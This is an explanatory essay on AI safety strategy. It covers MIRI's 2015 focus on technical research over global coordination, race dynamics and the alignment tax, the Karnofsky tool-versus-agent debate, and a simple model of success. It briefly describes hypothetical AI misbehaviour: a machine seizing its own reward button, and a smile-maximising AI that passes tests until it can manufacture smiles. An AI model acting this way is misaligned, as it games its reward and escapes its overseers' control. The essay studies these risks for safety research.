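# Technical research and global coordination in AI safety, and the competitive pressure to cut corners

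## The two kinds of work and the terms used

Making advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe involves two kinds of work. The scientific work is finding out how to build AI systems that reliably do what their makers intend. The political work is getting the companies and states that build these systems to take enough care. In July 2015, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, explained in a post titled *MIRI's Approach* that it did the scientific work almost exclusively. It chose its researchers for their skill in mathematics and computer science, "rather than forecasting expertise or political acumen". MIRI conceded that knowing the correct design is "useless if the right system does not in fact get built", so a good outcome also depends on global coordination to counter "short-term incentives to cut corners". It called this coordination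 an important task but left it to others.

Nate Soares wrote the post eight weeks after he succeeded Luke Muehlhauser as MIRI's executive director, a change Muehlhauser announced in *June 2015 Newsletter*. In *Introductions* (2015), Soares says that he worked at Google until MIRI hired him, that he then spent a little over a year as a research fellow at MIRI, and that he wanted above all to enlarge the research team. When MIRI (2015) opened its summer fundraiser that July, it had three researchers, with two more about to start. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), an overview by the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives MIRI's 2014 revenue as $1,237,557. The fundraiser had five targets, from $250,000, which would pay for one to three more researchers, up to $6 million, which would pay for several teams working from different angles. MIRI listed no policy job at any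 of the five. It has since moved much of its effort to policy and public communication, but the 2015 post is still an unusually plain statement of the case for doing one kind of work and of what that leaves undone.

### Technical safety research and coordination

Technical safety research studies how to build AI systems that reliably do what people intend. Many researchers call the central problem alignment. The research spans mathematics, computer science and machine learning (the branch of computing in which programs learn from data).

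In the 2015 post, Soares gives the example of an engineer who has a computer the size of Jupiter and wants it to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible, with diamond defined as carbon atoms that each bond to four others. He wrote that nobody knew how to program this. The machine would have to model the world, predict how each of its possible actions would change it, and measure the diamond in each predicted world. With unlimited computing power, the methods of the time could search every possible program for the ones that fit the machine's observations, but no one could point to the part of such a program that represents a carbon atom. MIRI wanted a theory of world-models that a system can inspect, and in which it can still find the diamond after it learns that atoms consist of smaller particles.

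Other technical work stays much closer to existing systems. GiveWell's two scientific advisers on the subject in 2015, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei (now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic), recommended research on calibration, which is a system's ability to tell predictions that are very probably right from those that rest on confusing data and could be badly wrong. An engineer can measure this today by collecting the cases in which the system reports 90 per cent confidence and checking whether it was right in nine out of ten.

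Coordination means arrangements among companies or states that make each of them act more safely than it would alone. The most important parties are the developers, the companies or state projects that build the most capable AI systems. In May 2024, sixteen AI companies made safety commitments at a summit in Seoul organised by the South Korean and British governments (Capelouto, 2024, *The AI safety movement is waning*). On 29 September 2026, six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each signatory is to run internal controls on its models, appoint a team to oversee them, bring in an outside assessor and set up a board committee to hear from the team and the assessor.

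It is doubtful whether either of these counts as coordination in the strict sense. Both are voluntary, and according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter article *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, the four commitments in the Accord hardly go beyond what the leading companies had already promised. A promise does not improve safety if a company would have done the same thing without it. Another part of the Accord has more potential, according to the article, because the companies will meet regularly to set safety standards, and antitrust law had made them wary of such talks.

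Agreements between states vary in how much they require. In September 2026, Amodei ranked several possible agreements by difficulty (*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). He thought a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. He thought an agreement among rival powers to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI systems that develop improved versions of themselves would be harder still.

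Forecasting and political acumen, which MIRI did not select for, belong mainly to coordination work. Coordination needs political acumen because somebody has to know which terms governments and firms could accept, and whom to approach first. Forecasting, the attempt to estimate when and how new AI capabilities will arrive, is of some use to everyone. In *I am Nate Soares AMA*, a public question-and-answer session of June 2015, Soares listed unknowns that he thought strategically important, including how many major insights still separated researchers from strong AI, how far ahead the leading developer would be, and whether there would be an arms race. A negotiator can hardly start without an answer to the last two, although a mathematician can work on world-models without one. According to GiveWell, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that was awarding research grants that year, likewise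 expected the policy centres it might fund to forecast in detail how AI development would go under different policies.

### Two firms that would both rather test for longer

The "incentives to cut corners" are easiest to see in a case that has nothing to do with AI. Two firms are each about to launch an electric scooter, and each can test its brakes for three months or for nine. Buyers will spend $20 million in all. If the firms launch on the same day, each takes $10 million; if one launches six months before the other, it takes $15 million and leaves its rival $5 million. The long test costs a firm $2 million more than the short one. The short test misses faults, and recalls then cost the firm $4 million. In millions of dollars, and leaving out costs that are the same either way, the firms end up with these sums:

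| | B tests for nine months | B tests for three months |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests for nine months** | A 8, B 8 | A 3, B 11 |
| **A tests for three months** | A 11, B 3 | A 6, B 6 |

If A expects B to run the long test, A gets $8 million by doing the same and $11 million by running the short test. If A expects B to run the short test, A gets $3 million by running the long test and $6 million by running the short one. The short test therefore leaves A $3 million better off whatever B does, and B can make the same calculation about A. So both test for three months and get $6 million each, although they would have got $8 million each if both had tested for nine.

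This is a race, in which competitors gain by finishing before their rivals and can go faster by taking less care. Both firms choosing short tests is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. It is also a collective-action problem, in which everyone in a group would be better off if they all did something, but each gains by not doing it. This can happen even if neither firm is reckless or badly informed, and even if the managers of both would rather test for longer.

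A safety tax is the extra money, extra time or lost performance that comes with building something the safer way. Much of the literature on AI calls it an alignment tax. For a scooter firm, the tax is $7 million, made up of $2 million for the longer test and $5 million in sales that go to the other firm. Careful testing saves only $4 million in recalls, so the careful firm loses.

Besides harming the firms, a scooter whose brakes fail may hit a pedestrian who bought nothing from either of them. If no court or regulator makes the firm pay for the injury, the injury is an externality, a cost of one party's action that falls on others, so that party does not take it into account. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives a real example. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault, which endangered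 pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the cars.

Externalities and races are separate problems, because an agreement between the competitors solves only the race. If recalls cost each firm $1 million instead of $4 million, two firms negotiating with each other would agree on the short test, since each would get $9 million from it and only $8 million from the long one. Their agreement would leave pedestrians no better off.

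With the original figures, there are two ways to get both firms to test properly. An engineer might invent a test rig that finds in three months the faults that used to take nine. The safety tax would then no longer include lost sales and would fall to $2 million, less than the $4 million that careful testing saves, so both firms would test properly without having to trust each other. Alternatively, a regulator or the firms themselves might set a common rule, meaning a limit that binds every competitor at once. If the rule requires nine months of testing, both firms get 8.

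Each remedy has a weakness. A common rule needs verification, which means checking that each party keeps the agreement rather than taking its word for it. Anyone can see when a scooter goes on sale, but it is harder to see how thoroughly the firm tested the brakes. The rig can lead to risk compensation, which means that people take more risk because a safety measure has made an activity less dangerous. A firm that is sure of its brakes may decide to sell a faster scooter.

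Askell and colleagues, who were all at OpenAI when they wrote, think this reasoning carries over to AI if being first is worth a good deal. Careful AI development does take time and money, buyers are in a poor position to judge how safe a complex model is, and some of the harm falls on people who never bought it. But they concede that being first may not be worth that much, and cite studies in which latecomers often did better than pioneers because they could copy the pioneers' research and learn from their mistakes. In the scooter example, once a six-month lead is worth less than $2 million in extra sales, the short test no longer pays and there is no problem left to solve. Askell and colleagues therefore present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic scenarios, not as a prediction. They add that the race doesn't need a finishing line, since a company that only has to stay ahead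 also has reason to hurry.

Many people inside the companies believe that the condition holds. In 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", which The Decoder covered in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories know this pressure at first hand, but their statement does not measure how much it lowers safety, and they also have an interest in explaining why their employers have not slowed down.

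### Why the division matters

Technical research and global coordination compete for money and for people's time. In 2015 they competed for the same fund, after Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. The institute invited proposals in computer science, law, ethics and economics, as well as for policy centres. GiveWell reported over 300 applications, which requested nearly $100 million in total. People are harder to reassign than money, since a good mathematician may make a poor diplomat, but their time is also limited. Soares said in the June session that as director he would be thinking a lot more about global coordination and a lot less about particular mathematical problems.

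When he was asked in that session what nobody was doing that somebody really should, he named policy work and international coordination. Yet MIRI's *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015) describes the institute as the only organisation that specialised in long-term technical research on alignment. What a small organisation ought to do depends on what others are doing, and in 2015 others were doing very little of either kind of work.

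The two kinds of work may also need each other. Soares's concession suggests why research needs coordination, since a safe design protects nobody until a developer builds it. In 2026 the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* defined such agreements as coordinated commitments among the leading laboratories to slow the development of capabilities until safety research catches up. These agreements depend on research too, because the extra time is of little use if no one does the research. Amodei, who called for such a slowdown in September 2026, wanted the time used for alignment, security, testing and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*.

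Negotiators also need something to measure, but the same model can pass or fail depending on which benchmark or mock attack the testers choose. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists this difficulty first among those it recommends that states and companies tackle together. Work on it is part of technical governance research, which is technical work that makes it possible to write, check and enforce rules or agreements on AI. A computer scientist who does this research is working on coordination, so the two kinds of work do not divide neatly by profession.

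People still disagree about how strong the dependence is, and Soares described it differently in two places within a few weeks. In June he described research and coordination as alternative "paths to victory". Either somebody builds an aligned AI powerful enough to stop dangerous ones from improving themselves explosively, or the world coordinates on a very large scale to gain time to proceed carefully. He thought both were hard but found the aligned AI path "slightly more promising". If they are alternatives, an organisation may reasonably back the better one. In the July post he described them as parts of one puzzle, which would mean that an organisation working on one part relies on others to supply the rest.

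Three questions follow from this. Is it sensible for an organisation to specialise in technical research and leave coordination to others? Does the research have any value if coordination never happens? How does competition among developers affect the care each takes over safety and their chances of reaching an agreement?

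## Why some organisations choose mathematics and computer science

MIRI specialised in 2015 because its three researchers could not study every way in which advanced AI might arrive and go wrong. It kept to technical work and considered only AI that arrives as new software, which left out, for example, computer emulations of a human brain. Soares endorsed research on the other routes to advanced AI and did not claim that the areas MIRI left out mattered less. He thought it quite plausible that the first superintelligent systems would not be software designed by humans.

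A small organisation could use its size to justify almost any specialty, though, including diplomacy. MIRI was distinctive in how it chose technical problems at a time when nobody had a machine smarter than a human to study.

### How MIRI chose its problems

MIRI's researchers asked what they would still not know how to do if the task were much easier, for example if they had unlimited computing power or the machine had a very simple goal. Slow hardware could not explain the problems that remained, so some basic idea had to be missing.

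MIRI then applied three filters. A problem had to be tractable, meaning that mathematicians could make progress on it immediately. It had to be uncrowded, meaning that people working to make AI more capable would probably not solve it along the way. Better image recognition would fail this test, since companies make money from it. Finally, the problem had to be critical, meaning that people could not safely leave it for a machine to solve. Many technical problems can wait until AI systems are able to work on them, but MIRI thought it unwise to let a system design reliable reasoning if its own reasoning was unreliable.

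Some organisations chose mathematics and computer science in large part because these fields offered tractable problems. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* names three challenges. The one with the most questions open to immediate work was finding an agent design that reliably pursues a given set of objectives, even in situations its programmers did not foresee. This became known as highly reliable agent design. The number of open questions gives mathematicians a good reason to start with this challenge, but it is not evidence that most of the danger lies there.

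Soares used a 2002 experiment to argue that building systems and testing them is not enough. Bird and Layzell had used a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds many candidate designs and keeps the best, to design an oscillator (a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal). One of the resulting circuits did not use the capacitors that human designers rely on. Instead, the tracks on the board picked up radio waves from a nearby computer, and the circuit amplified them. It would have failed in a room without a computer. Tests on a simulated board would have missed this fault unless somebody had thought to simulate radio reception. Soares inferred that a search process smarter than its designers would find many more solutions of this kind, and that people would need both to test it and to understand why it produces only acceptable solutions.

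He expected little disagreement about the filters. He wrote that the controversial part was the claim that imagining an easier task leads to problems whose solutions will make AI safer, whatever its eventual design.

### Problems that a faster computer would not solve

The claim depends on a distinction between two kinds of open problem. People know how to solve some problems in principle and lack only the computing power or the shortcuts to solve them in practice. For others, they could not write a program to solve them even for an infinitely fast computer.

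Chess has been in both positions. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that a famous chess-playing machine must have a man hidden inside it. He was right, but one of his reasons was that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last and no move in chess does. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly. It would list every legal move, every reply to each, and so on until every line ended in a win, a loss or a draw. It would then work backwards, choosing the best move for whichever side was to play. No real computer can finish the list, but from then on programmers knew what they were approximating. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion, came forty-six years after Shannon's paper by MIRI's count.

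By this standard, researchers in 2015 had already solved much of AI in principle. Soares asks the reader to imagine an indestructible box that displays pictures with questions about them and scores each answer. With unlimited computing power, a machine could search all programs up to a certain length, treating each as a guess about how the box works. It would keep the programs that fit its observations so far and favour the simpler ones. A standard method gives a program *h* of *ℓ(h)* bits the weight 2^(−*ℓ(h)*), so each extra bit halves the weight. If *S_h(a)* is the score that *h* predicts for an answer *a*, the machine gives the answer for which the sum of 2^(−*ℓ(h)*) × *S_h(a)* over the remaining programs is largest. The same method would work for a box that holds conversations. The machine needs only a predicted score from each program, so it never has to examine how the program works.

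The diamond-making machine receives no such score from its environment, so it has to identify the carbon in its own predictions. Programmers could avoid this problem by having a supervisor press a reward button whenever the machine does something useful, and telling it to maximise presses. But the machine would then be pursuing presses instead of diamond, and if it could reach the button, the plan with the highest score would probably be to take control of it. This is why Soares made his box indestructible. He added that a supervisor much less intelligent than the machine cannot always tell which behaviour deserves a reward.

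Since then, there has been much progress on the problems that researchers could already solve in principle. In 2015, Soares described language processing as nowhere near solved in practice; large language models now hold conversations and answer questions on most subjects. Developers train them partly with a version of the reward button, in which people or other models rate the answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The industry has therefore bypassed the diamond problem. How long it can keep doing so depends on how well people can judge the work of systems more capable than themselves, which was Soares's worry.

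Soares's historical examples only partly support his argument. Turing and Church worked out a theory of computation before there were computers to use it, and Kolmogorov gave probability firm foundations after centuries of paradox. These are all successes, and Soares doesn't count the theories that people built in advance and never used. He also conceded that researchers could probably have taken neural networks quite far without any formal theory of probability. The examples make it more likely that theory helps people who want a machine to be reliable, if it is developed in time, but they don't show that theory has to come before powerful machines.

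### The dispute of 2012 and 2013

Until 2013 MIRI was called the Singularity Institute, and it ran an annual public conference and courses in rational thinking alongside its research. It hoped to develop a theory of "Friendliness" that would ensure the first very powerful AI had goals compatible with what humans want. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of GiveWell, explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors.

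Karnofsky thought that such a theory would be too fragile to trust. Even if the institute produced a formal argument that its AI was safe, and a hundred of the world's most able and experienced people checked it, he put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. He quoted Wei Dai's comment that cryptographers had been proving their schemes secure for decades and still found proofs that were wrong or that defined security wrongly. The same problem weakens Soares's use of the oscillator, because a proof, like a simulation, misses the radio signal if nobody thinks of radio.

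Karnofsky also asked why a powerful AI should act on its own. Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. He called this kind of software a tool, as opposed to an agent, which carries out the best plan it finds. He thought most software could run as a tool, and that an advanced tool might help so much with safety research that it would make all the earlier theory pointless. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the Internet was in use, and thought there was a more than 90 per cent chance that its distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would prove meaningless or irrelevant.

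Some people had told Karnofsky that programmers would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that a programmer reckless enough to do that would be unlikely to slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness. The remedy would then be security measures that stop people from launching dangerous systems. If he was right, a race leaves nobody who would apply safety theory, even later.

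The first half of his argument, that tools would come first, has held up better than the second, that developers would be content with them. Language models reached the public as programs that answer questions, which is close to what he had in mind. Developers soon gave them the means to run code, browse the web and carry out long tasks unsupervised, because customers would pay for that.

Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, read a draft of Karnofsky's criticism and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or had received no clear answer in writing. One complaint was that the staff spent most of their time on things other than AI or theory. In April 2013 MIRI (2013) announced that it had handed over the conference and the courses, would do less public outreach and would put most of its research effort into mathematics. MIRI did not mention Karnofsky in its explanation,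 but the change addressed that complaint.

Muehlhauser gave three reasons for preferring mathematics to strategic research, the study of how AI will develop and which interventions would help. First, good strategic research was hard to buy, because very few people had the knowledge for it and most of the existing analysis had never been clearly written up. Second, MIRI had a comparative advantage in the mathematics, because Eliezer Yudkowsky, its best-known researcher, had done more than anyone to develop the technical theory. Third, mathematicians can work on a crisp problem without sharing MIRI's assumptions about the future. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, for example, commented on a draft result within hours of MIRI posting it. Oxford and Cambridge, meanwhile, had begun doing outreach with a prestige that MIRI could not match.

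Muehlhauser wrote that more strategic research would have high value if it was good, and MIRI's researcher Carl Shulman was to spend nearly all of 2013 on strategy. But a critic complained publicly that MIRI was pushing hard to interest people in its mathematics, some of which might help to build more capable AI, while making almost no effort to interest them in strategy. Muehlhauser replied that most of MIRI's publications were about strategy. MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) gives this some support by devoting a whole post to that year's strategic and explanatory writing. Still, past publications do not settle what the next researcher should work on. Muehlhauser also admitted that his colleagues had known some strategic arguments for more than five years without writing them down. The critic concluded that useful strategic research was fairly cheap to fund, because much of the work would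 be writing.

That October, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky met Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei to discuss MIRI's strategy. Steinhardt was then a graduate student in computer science, and Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics. MIRI published a summary and a 62-page edited transcript (MIRI, 2014). In the transcript, Muehlhauser said he expected some strategic insights to come only from trying to build safe systems. He also said that technical problems attracted very able people who might then think about strategy as well. Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job.

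Much of the argument was about what testing can establish. Yudkowsky accepted that if every trial is an independent draw from the same barrel, a thousand successes in a row make a failure on the next draw less likely than one in a thousand. (Laplace's rule of succession, which initially treats all failure rates as equally likely, gives one in 1,002.) But once a machine becomes far more intelligent, its behaviour is no longer a draw from the same barrel. He imagined an AI that makes people happy because its goal is to produce smiles. It passes every test until it can manufacture smiling faces directly, and then it no longer needs to make people happy. Amodei found it odd that an AI with such a detailed model of people would have so crude a goal. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would understand the difference between smiles and happiness, but its programmers would have misunderstood its goal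 because they had seen only its behaviour.

Steinhardt said that the more technical work researchers do, the later in development a safety method can be introduced. Developers need little persuasion to adopt a method that fits an almost finished system, but inventing one takes a lot of research. A method that requires them to build differently from the start takes less research but much more outreach. In the year MIRI cut back its outreach, Yudkowsky favoured building safety in from the start, which by Steinhardt's reasoning needs the most outreach. Yudkowsky resolved this by giving up on persuading most developers. He had never had much hope of handing results to an arbitrary AI project, and was counting on one that had taken safety seriously from the beginning.

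### The forecasts inside the filters

MIRI did not hire forecasters, but its filters depend on forecasts, because calling a problem uncrowded means predicting that other people will not work on it. Soares defended his prediction in the summer of 2015, when a reader asked what MIRI would do that Google would not. He answered that industry pursues profits expected within the next few years, and that academics had grown wary of talking about human-level AI after earlier over-promising. MIRI reports that when he described his research problems to people in industry, they usually said that the tools would be useful, that they were not working on them, and that he should let them know if he found any answers. Some asked why he thought anybody needed such tools. These responses are fair evidence that nobody else was working on the problems, but they do not show whether others had overlooked them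 or had rightly decided not to pursue them.

MIRI's own researchers treated the choice as provisional. In a public question session in October 2016, they were asked what would make them give up on the institute (MIRI, 2016). Soares replied that he would think it less important if he learned that universities and companies would do the missing research anyway. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen gave a similar answer and added that he would probably do something else if theory was moving too slowly and he expected transformative AI soon.

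The filter for critical problems depends on a forecast too. MIRI assumed that people would have to solve certain problems before they had machines they could trust to solve them. Karnofsky's tool could have reversed that order by helping with safety theory before any dangerous agent existed. Mathematics can't settle which of them was right, because that depends on the order in which abilities appear and on how far people can check a machine's research.

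Tractability is easier to check, at least in hindsight. In 2015 Soares named five large open problems and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any one of them within five years. Scott Garrabrant soon developed logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Soares counted it as serious progress on two of the five problems, perhaps three. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought the result important. But the research advisers of the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder, did not think this line of work was likely to matter for safety. They had the same doubt about work on decision theory and on how a system can reason about a smarter one. MIRI could evidently solve problems of the kind it had chosen, but people disagreed about whether solving them would make any AI system safer. The disagreement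 lasted, and Rice and Manheim (2022) still rank the approach among the most controversial and ambitious in the field in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety*.

Strategic judgement could also change an organisation's mathematical research. When MIRI (2017) began to explore new research directions, one reason it gave was a change in its overall picture of the strategic landscape. Even an organisation that hires only mathematicians needs someone to judge how much time is left and what others are doing.

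The argument from comparative advantage has a different limit. It shows who should do which work, but not how much of each the field needs. Suppose a mathematician can produce four useful technical results a year or one useful policy proposal, while a lawyer can produce one result or three proposals. The mathematician should do the mathematics. But if the field already has forty mathematicians and two lawyers, and more technical results than anyone is putting into practice, a donor who can fund one more salary should hire a lawyer. Muehlhauser's point about cost comes closer to answering how much of each to fund, because money is no use for work that nobody can buy, however valuable that work would be. But he was judging what MIRI could buy in 2013, and a university or a government might have found strategists more easily.

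*Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work* quotes another defence, which Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, offered in 2017. She argued that because nobody knows which assumptions about AI are true, the field should cover as many of the reasonable ones as it can, and that MIRI's research relied on a combination no other group was exploring. This is a good argument for having one such group, even if its assumptions are probably false, but it gets weaker with each additional group that shares them. Soares, by contrast, thought in 2015 that the approach could grow dramatically.

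Hiring staff for one skill also makes it harder for an organisation to change course. In 2016 MIRI spent roughly six hours on research for every hour on outreach. When it announced a turn towards policy in 2024, a commenter on MIRI (2024) wondered whether staff it may have hired largely for their technical knowledge could make the switch.

### Whether the theory carried over to deep learning

Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, seriously challenged the claim about "any design". Soares noticed that the standard objection to his work changed from 2014, when people asked how he could do useful research without anyone knowing what design future AI would have, to 2015, when they asked how he could do it when Google was obviously going to build such AI from neural networks. He answered both objections in much the same way, saying that MIRI was developing basic conceptual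 tools, comparable to probability theory, that would make many kinds of system easier to understand and verify. He did not expect AI smarter than humans within ten years, and he thought it unclear who would build it or how.

Engineers might use such a theory as a blueprint, or it might give them clearer ideas for finding faults in systems they built by other means. It is hard to use as a blueprint in deep learning, because nobody writes the system's reasoning by hand and an ideal method of reasoning therefore has no obvious place to go. The designers of AlphaGo, the program that beat leading players at Go, understood its search and training procedures but not what the trained network was computing. MIRI adjusted somewhat, and by October 2016 it was dividing its research time between the old agenda and a new one on machine learning led by Jessica Taylor. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017)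 also credits Taylor with writing up the main reasons for the older work. She said in the question session that she would find it hard to think about alignment without thinking about how people train learning systems through feedback.

Soares (2018) emphasised clearer ideas. He called the aim "deconfusion", by which he meant becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident. For example, even the best mathematicians of 1700 got confused about infinity in ways that an ordinary student now avoids, because later mathematicians developed better concepts. He acknowledged that machine learning researchers were not using logical induction, and said that they were not supposed to. Logical induction mattered to him because nobody could have written down any theory of that kind a few years earlier.

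This answers the complaint that the theory had no applications, but it makes success very hard to recognise, because lack of use is no evidence against a result that nobody is supposed to use. Soares acknowledged that the case for MIRI's progress rested mostly on abstract argument, with only weak support from working demonstrations.

MIRI's new research directions of 2018 were more practical. Its researchers wrote software, much of it in the programming language Haskell, to test their intuitions quickly. They wanted new foundations for optimisation that would be transparent from the outset, as an alternative to gradient descent, which trains a neural network by adjusting it a little at a time to reduce its errors. They also looked for parts of thinking that a program could carry out in a form people can follow. MIRI had previously known how to speed up its work only with an unusual type of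 mathematician, but it could now also use good engineers and set out to hire them.

It also stopped publishing most of its results. Some safety ideas do nothing to make AI more powerful. Interval arithmetic, for example, can be used to find how large the error in a calculation could be, but it does not make any calculation faster. Other ideas are more like probability theory, which helped people to invent modern machine learning. Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance which kind an idea would be, and he found that researchers thought more freely when they did not have to worry about it. He expected secrecy to reduce outside criticism and make it harder to recruit and raise money. The loss of criticism was probably the most serious of these drawbacks, because the organisation's results were already hard to judge.

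By then MIRI had narrowed its work further than in 2015. It no longer aimed to influence other researchers or build up the field, because it thought most people with its concerns were already doing that. As before, this choice rested on an estimate of what others were doing. The search for a replacement for gradient descent was also hard to reconcile with the promise of tools that would work for any design. Soares now thought that a very advanced AI built on the principles of 2018 would be too opaque to align in practice. If so, theory could make such systems safe only if developers changed how they built them, and someone would have to get them to do so.

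In 2026 the most capable systems are still neural networks that developers train by gradient descent, though on a far larger scale. Soares had said that if deep learning was already close to human-level AI, most of the value of MIRI's work would have to come from applying it directly to deep learning. MIRI later judged that the research push had largely failed.

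## Why a correct design must still be built

If MIRI's researchers had worked out how to build a powerful AI system that reliably does what people intend, the design alone would not have made anyone safer. It would have had to be ready before someone built a dangerous system by other means. Developers would have had to know about it, believe they needed it, be able to tell it from designs that only appear to work, and accept its safety tax. They would also have had to deploy it before any rival deployed an unsafe system.

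### How each step can fail

Research can take too long. By 2024 MIRI had lost some of its hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. A reader who commented on its announcement thought that ten years might be enough, partly because only ten or twenty people had tried original lines of attack. Turning a finished theory into a working system also takes time. *A model I use when making plans to reduce AI x-risk* quotes a dialogue by Yudkowsky in which one character expects a careful project to take at least two years or 50 per cent longer than a careless one, whichever is less, and calls even this very optimistic. By that estimate, if a careless team needs three years, a careful team with the same people and tools needs at least four and a half.

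Developers may never hear of the design, a risk that MIRI increased when it stopped publishing most of its results. Or they may hear of it and see no need for it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, proposed delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the loudest objection was that superintelligence is not coming soon, so there is no reason to make large sacrifices to deal with it. A developer who thinks this will not make sacrifices for a safe design either, and a better proof that the design works won't help, because the developer doubts the danger.

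Those who do want a safe design may pick the wrong one. Anthropic judged on its alignment blog in 2025 that researchers were unlikely, in the short term, to understand the risk well enough to predict reliably whether a given attempt to align a model would work. Another comment on MIRI's announcement suggested there could be "fake progress" that most people cannot tell from real progress. Competition makes this mistake more likely. If two designs pass the same tests and the unsafe one is cheaper, a developer in a hurry will probably choose it.

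A developer can also choose the right design and build it badly. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, which summarises a rough draft published with the AI Futures Project's proposal, mentions this as a reason a leading company might not want to step aside and hand its safety methods to its rivals. The draft warns that this argument may be self-serving, since it gives a company an excuse to keep its lead.

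Even a developer who trusts the design may reject it as too slow or too expensive. Krueger (2023) adds in *Sociotechnical AI safety* that protection against human extinction is a common good. A company that pays for it also protects its rivals and everyone else, so it has too little incentive to spend enough. If four developers pay and a fifth does not, the fifth company's system may still harm the users of the other four.

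A plan that needs every one of these steps to succeed is less likely to work than any single step. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* criticises Google's April 2025 safety plan on these grounds, listing eight conditions that must all hold. If each condition independently had a 90 per cent chance of holding, the whole plan would have a 43 per cent chance of succeeding. Adding alternatives raises the chance of success, so if two independent methods each have a 50 per cent chance of working, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one does.

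### The chance of success as a product

The simplest formula groups the steps into two. Let *p* be the probability that a correct design is ready in time. Let *q* be the probability that every developer that matters uses it, given that it is ready. The chance of success is *p* × *q*.

Take *p* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.1, numbers chosen only for illustration. A donor can pay for research that raises *p* by 0.1 or for coordination that raises *q* by 0.1:

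| | *p* | *q* | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Research | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Coordination | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

Research adds 0.01 and coordination adds 0.02. An increase in *p* helps only when developers would use the design, which is one case in ten, while an increase in *q* helps only when there is a design to use, which is one case in five. Equal improvements therefore do more good on the smaller factor, so research adds more when *q* exceeds *p*. With *p* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.5, for example, research adds 0.05 and coordination adds 0.02.

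However, equal improvements in *p* and *q* rarely cost the same. Suppose, with the original numbers, that a million dollars would raise *p* by 0.03 if spent on research, or *q* by 0.01 if spent on coordination. Research would add 0.003 and coordination 0.002, so the donor should pay for research even though *q* is the smaller factor. Muehlhauser made this case for specialising in 2013, when he thought MIRI could buy good mathematics more easily than good strategy.

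In the formula, Soares's "useless" means that *q* is zero, so no value of *p* helps. Likewise, if *p* is zero, persuading every developer to adopt the correct design achieves nothing, because no correct design exists.

The product is too simple, mainly because work on one factor can also change the other. Research can raise *q* as well as *p*, since developers are more likely to use a design with a low safety tax. Suppose the research in the table also lowers the safety tax, raising *q* from 0.1 to 0.25. The chance of success becomes 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075, nearly twice what coordination achieved. But coordination can also raise *p*, because an agreement to slow down gives researchers more time. If it raises *p* to 0.4 while doubling *q*, the chance is 0.08, slightly higher than with research. A donor comparing the two therefore has to estimate these side effects, which in this example are larger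 than the direct effects.

The formula also leaves out safe outcomes that need no new design, such as when developers' existing methods turn out to be good enough. It treats adoption as all or nothing, although the harm from one careless developer may depend on how much more capable its system is than the safe ones.

### Reducing the safety tax and paying it

In *Current work in AI alignment*, a talk published in 2020, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described two ways of dealing with the safety tax. According to the EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, one is to get developers to bear the tax, by persuading them individually or helping them coordinate to bear it together. The other is to reduce it. Researchers can do this by improving kinds of algorithm that are already easy to align until they are competitive, or by finding ways to align the algorithms developers already use. MIRI tried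 to develop an easily aligned algorithm when it searched for an alternative to gradient descent. Most current safety research tries to align the algorithms already in use.

How much of the alignment tax remains depends on how far research can reduce it. markovial and Dakara describe the two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, aligning a system makes it useless, so the only choice is between unaligned AI and none. They expect the actual tax to fall somewhere between the two.

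In Arbital's *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, Christiano calls a system efficient if it is as cheap and effective as any other that people could build for the same task, and safe if it applies its efforts as its users would want. He thought society had a good chance of coping with a 10 per cent gap in efficiency between safe and unsafe systems, but probably could not cope with a tenfold one.

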